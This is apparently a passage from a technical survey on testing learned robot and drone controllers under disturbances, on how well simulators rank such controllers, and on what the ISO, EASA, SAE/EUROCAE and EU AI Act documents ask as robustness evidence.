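Few trials can be enough when the effect is large. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot was tested carrying 15 kilograms and walking on an oiled plastic sheet, with five trials per condition. The original policy failed every time. After adaptation with about 30 minutes of real data per task, the policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oil. If the original and adapted policies were equally good, differences this large would occur in less than 5 per cent of such tests for the load and less than 1 per cent for the oil.

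Testers can also change a load or slope gradually. *PushMimic* (2026) had a humanoid push a 10-kilogram box on a treadmill that tilted from 0 to 12.6 degrees over 46 seconds. In another test, people placed weights on the box during the push. The researchers replayed the same changes in a simulator without sensor noise or delay. Comparing the replay with the real run can show whether the robot changes its posture as predicted, which a comparison of success rates would miss.

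For drones, the added error is often small. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a palm-sized drone's average tracking error rose by 1.6 centimetres in wind of up to 2.5 metres per second. A swinging load of about a tenth of the drone's weight added 1.1 centimetres.

### Injected and natural disturbances

Testers choose the size and timing of an injected perturbation, so they can repeat it and divide its effect by its size. Natural disturbances have realistic patterns and include effects that nobody thought to inject, but their size is usually unknown, and the hardest ones may never occur during the test.

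In the one-variable example, suppose a steady wind pushes with a force of 0.3 that the tester can't measure, so the state x rests at 0.6. If the tester adds a push of 0.2, x moves to 1.0. Dividing the change of 0.4 by 0.2 gives the correct gain of 2, because comparing runs with and without the added push removes the wind from the calculation. But if the wind pushes with 0.6 on another day, the same added push takes the total force above 0.71 and x never returns. The tester should therefore record the natural conditions as well as the added push.

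*RAPTOR* (2025) tested drones under both natural and injected disturbances. A single policy controlled flight outdoors in a natural wind of about 7 metres per second, with gusts of up to 10. The researchers also hit drones with a tool, rested the tool on one in flight and blew air at them with a fan. They mostly documented the injected disturbances in pictures and videos, so these trials show that the policy recovered but not how its error grew as the disturbances got stronger.

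Natural conditions also change between the runs that a tester wants to compare. Bøhn and colleagues compared their network with a conventional autopilot on a day when the wind averaged 12.5 metres per second, 70 per cent of the drone's cruising speed. The network's commands were 2 per cent less smooth than the autopilot's in a roll manoeuvre and 44 per cent less smooth in a pitch manoeuvre, and the researchers could not rule out that gusts caused the larger difference. The drone was also damaged between the two sets of flights, while the network was not in control, and flew the second set with a new wing and duct tape. The network's success under those conditions is good evidence that it is robust, but the changes between flights make the comparison with the autopilot weak.

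Injected perturbations can miss a problem, as they did with the waste-collecting boat. All 14 injected conditions used targets that stayed still. During a drift of more than 7 minutes with the thrusters off, wind and current moved the boat at up to 0.29 metres per second, more than half its operating speed. In the final trials, the boat used its camera to find real bottles and collected 35 of 40 by itself. People had to steer it to the other five because the wind had blown them out of the search area.

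### When simulation ranks controllers correctly

A designer choosing between two controllers can use a simulator whose absolute numbers are wrong, as long as it ranks the controllers correctly.

In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation built from recordings of the real scene ranked three robot-arm policies correctly on both tasks tested. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in all but one case. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard based on real trials, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

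*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. In eight, the policy that did better in simulation also did better in real trials. In the ninth, the first policy succeeded in 40 per cent of real trials and 37.5 per cent of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35 per cent of real trials and 73.75 per cent of simulated ones. The simulator greatly overestimated the second policy's success rate, but which policy is really better remains uncertain, because confirming a difference of 5 points would take more than 1,000 trials per policy.

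Simulated and real results agree less closely for individual situations than for averages. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) paired real trials with simulated trials from similar starting conditions and found average correlations of 0.72 in one experiment and 0.59 in another. A simulator can therefore compare policies well but predict poorly which starting positions will cause a failure.

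According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), the ordinary correlation between simulated and real scores is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly. An alternative measure penalises each wrongly ordered pair by the difference in the two policies' real performance, so swapping two nearly equal policies adds only a small penalty.

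These studies mostly compare policies under ordinary conditions. Evidence from perturbed conditions is thinner, and the boat study is the most systematic. Simulated perturbations can also be too mild, as with the robot arm that coped with artificially darkened images but failed in a dimmed room with added noise. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real drone recovered from falls about as well as the simulated one by most measures, but the two differed more in how far they drifted. The paper attributes this mainly to the sensor that estimates motion from images of the ground, which can become very unreliable in some real conditions.

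Some simulation errors are regular enough to correct. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that real disturbances on a small drone differed from the simulated predictions by roughly a fixed scale and offset, which take little real data to estimate. Other errors appear abruptly when the machine's behaviour changes. In *Surrogate compliance modeling enables reinforcement learned locomotion gaits for soft robots* (2025), the simulated and real walking speeds of a robot with inflatable limbs agreed to within 6 per cent while the limbs stayed stiff. When the limbs buckled during crawling, the error rose to 30 per cent forwards and 47 per cent backwards.

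## What standards and regulators ask for

A company that wants to put a learned controller into an aircraft or a car has to convince a regulator. The main official documents describing the evidence it should supply are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the guidance and proposed rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a standard that the engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting together, the road-vehicle document ISO/PAS 8800, and the European Union's AI Act.

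| Document | Status in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (formal methods) | published in 2023 | voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (statistical methods) | draft | voluntary |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | published in 2024 | guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | proposed in June 2026 | guidance |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | proposed in November 2025 | none until EASA adopts it |
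| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | draft | voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published in 2024, due for revision | voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | in force, applies in stages | law |

None of the published documents sets a general limit on closed-loop gain or a minimum stability margin. They mostly tell developers to choose a threshold, justify it and show that the system meets it.

### Stability in the ISO/IEC 24029 series

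ISO/IEC (2023) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed", and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. A note adds that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. This contradicts the definition of sensitivity and looks like a mistake.

For a stability test, the developer must state the domain (a set of possible inputs described by measurable attributes), the range of outputs and the expected property. The property can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the domain can be before the output changes. It has to hold for every input in the domain, so passing on a test dataset is not enough. α,β-CROWN, the tool that checked the pendulum certificates, can supply evidence that the property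 holds across the domain.

In the one-variable example, suppose the requirement allows a sensor error of 0.1 to change the command by at most 0.08. The controller with a slope of 0.7 changes it by 0.07 in every state, so it passes. It still passes with the two-step delay that destabilises the loop, because the delay doesn't alter the network. The controller with a slope of 0.1 also passes, though it is too weak to stabilise the plant.

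The definition of stability fits a classifier better than a controller, because a controller's command has to change when the state changes, while a picture of a car should still get the label "car" after a small rotation. ISO/IEC recommends stability criteria for decisions such as classification, where the developer knows the right answer is similar across the domain.

Reachability comes closer to the behaviour of the loop because it describes whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment. The draft of part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) treats it as a variation of stability or sensitivity for an agent "used in a loop", where the inputs form a coherent sequence over time rather than independent cases.

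A reachability test can establish a gain, although neither definition mentions one. If forces on the one-variable loop never exceed 0.5 and x starts at zero, x cannot go beyond 1. Proving that states beyond 1 are unreachable therefore proves a peak gain of at most 2 for forces of that size. Forces of up to 0.8 can eventually drive x to any value.

The draft warns that a statistical test may miss the sequences that lead to a forbidden state, especially when the environment responds nonlinearly. It recommends statistical methods for this purpose only when the output has few dimensions and the tester can run enough sequences.

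### Thresholds in the draft on statistical methods

ISO/IEC closed the voting on the draft of part 3 in April 2026. The draft accepts several kinds of evidence, each with a threshold that the developer must fix before the test:

- the drop in performance between expected and perturbed conditions
- the share of test cases that fail under a known perturbation
- the estimated probability that the network violates a robustness property

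A simulation sweep can supply the first, and random trials can supply the other two. Developers must test perturbations separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. After moving a network to different hardware, they should check that the change in arithmetic has not pushed it past a threshold.

The pass rule for test cases compares the measured failure rate with the threshold, regardless of the number of trials. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a controller that never fails in 20 trials passes, although that result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 13.9 per cent. A careful developer would compare the upper confidence bound with the threshold instead.

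The draft recommends using estimates based on a network's local Lipschitz constant only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

### EASA's guidance for aircraft

The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper distinguishes three properties. Stability of training means that small changes in the training process, such as different data or a different random start, lead to a similar network. Stability of the trained model concerns small fluctuations in its inputs, such as sensor noise. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, including inputs outside the network's design range.

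EASA asks applicants to test stability on the version of the network that will run on the aircraft, under the perturbations they expect in service. These tests should include normal cases, singular points and edge cases throughout the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the machine-learning part must work as intended. Robustness tests should include bad weather, such as snow or fog for a camera system, and inputs from outside that domain. EASA gives no figure for either property.

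Under its more specific coverage rule, the evaluation of performance should cover all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. If an applicant reads this as requiring every pair of values, six parameters with five values each can be covered in 25 well-chosen tests, compared with 15,625 for every full combination. But those 25 tests include only a fifth of the combinations of three values, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only when speed is high, weight is low and a sensor reading is late.

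The Concept Paper is not binding, but a regulator can make such guidance a requirement for a particular product through a special condition, an extra rule for a design whose new features the existing rules do not cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on the first issue of EASA's paper.

### The rule proposals of 2025 and 2026

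In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, they cover systems that assist people or act under their supervision, but exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. A network with sole control of an airliner's elevators would therefore fall outside the proposal.

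The numbers in the proposed risk assessment concern hazards, not stability. An "extremely improbable" event, for example, occurs less than once in a billion operating hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. For very rare failures, applicants have to rely on analysis, backup systems and monitors that detect a fault and switch the network off.

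AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general specifications into the rules for individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal in a September status paper for Asia-Pacific regulators.

The proposed third issue of the Concept Paper is more relevant to the controllers in the earlier sections because it adds reinforcement learning. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, explains that applicants declare the conditions the system can handle and need more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. EASA does not expect anyone to verify every behaviour of a learning system.

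### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

Since 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which tracks the working group's documents, gives a later date of 31 December 2026.

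Applicants have no final requirement to meet until the standard is published. EUROCAE described the draft as a process standard when it opened a consultation in 2025, so the standard will probably specify how to develop and check a system more than how stable the system must be. The working group also plans a separate analysis of the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. Developers who use reinforcement learning may therefore wait longer for agreed methods than those who use supervised learning.

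### Road vehicles and the AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers the risk of undesired safety-related behaviour "at the vehicle level", including behaviour that results from insufficient outputs of an AI system. It applies to series-production road vehicles except mopeds. Developers use properties of the AI system to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, so they have to connect each test of a network to something the vehicle might do.

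ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general figure for stability, though its draft included a subclause on choosing metrics and thresholds. A suitable test for a learned steering controller would be a sweep or a worst-case search that measures the car's distance from its lane centre. A bound on the change in steering command could support a safety argument but not replace that test. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

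Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and backup or fail-safe plans can help. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't specify a numerical threshold or a test method. Because the article applies to the whole system, perturbation tests of the closed loop are more relevant evidence than tests of the network alone. The article uses "feedback loops" to mean cases where a system that keeps learning uses its own outputs as inputs, not the feedback in a control loop.

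The Act's original timetable applied the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed simplifying the Act's implementation, including by moving the dates back, so developers should check the amended timetable. The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the Act's requirements.

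### What an applicant would have to supply

For example, a network might reduce the effect of gusts on a small passenger aircraft by reading pitch angle, pitch rate and airspeed and adding a correction to the conventional autopilot's elevator command. The correction can use at most a tenth of the elevator's travel, and the pilot can switch it off. The developer trained the network on recorded data and froze its weights. If the safety assessment confirms that no correction within this limit could cause a catastrophe, the function could fall within EASA's 2025 proposal.

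| Evidence | Example | Tests the closed loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | ranges of speed, height, weight, turbulence and sensor noise | no |
| Stability of training | ten networks from different random starts, with similar errors | no |
| Stability of the network | limit on the change in correction when the pitch reading shifts by 0.2 degrees | no |
| Robustness | iced airspeed sensor, speeds outside the domain | only if a simulated or real aircraft responds |
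| Behaviour on the flight computer | outputs within tolerance, longest computing time | no |
| Integration with sensors and actuators | repeated gusts with the real equipment | yes, if the aircraft's motion feeds back |
| Behaviour of the aircraft | gain and delay margins, response to gusts, effect of a faulty correction | yes |

This evidence depends on the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the domain as a key part of the developer's argument, because it also guides the choice of training data. If the domain leaves out sensor delay, for example, the developer could cover all of it without testing a delay.

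The numbers have to come from the applicant's own requirements, though for the last row the usual flight-control margins of 6 decibels in gain and 45 degrees in phase apply. EASA expects requirements for latency and worst-case execution time, but the applicant has to work out how much delay the aircraft can tolerate and should set the computing-time limit from the measured delay margin.

### Does the safety assessment cover the loop?

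A developer can complete five of the table's seven rows before running the controller in closed loop. This is the main objection to network-level criteria, because a controller can pass all of them and still oscillate in flight, as the fixed-wing drone did when its real delay apparently exceeded the simulated one.

EASA treats tests of the network as only one part of the evidence. It says applicants should test the machine-learning part on its target computer and then within its subsystem, with representative interfaces to the sensors. For the fully integrated system, EASA relies on established aviation methods, in particular the development guideline ED-79B/ARP4754B. An unstable loop that contains a network should therefore fail the same flight-control requirements as an unstable conventional loop.

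This reply is convincing for the gust function because the function's correction is limited. An engineer can treat the network's output as an unknown disturbance and ignore how the network works. In the one-variable example, a network that adds at most 0.1 to the conventional command can move x by at most 0.2, whatever it has learned, as long as the actuator has force to spare. Proving a gain for the conventional loop is then enough to bound the network's effect.

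The reply is weaker for a network that has full control, such as a walking policy, because no trusted controller remains when the network's output is treated as unknown. System-level verification also depends on having the right requirements, and EASA acknowledges in its status paper that requirements may be hard to write in a way that fully describes the behaviour of data-driven systems. Margins measured at a few flight conditions are also less informative for a network, because its slope can change sharply between those conditions.

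One official document, the machine learning handbook from the European space standards body ECSS (2024), does illustrate the robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network separately from robustness to input variation. It also shows a dynamic system rewritten as a linear system with quadratic constraints, the approach behind many of the certificates described earlier. Because it is a handbook, it does not require engineers to use this method.
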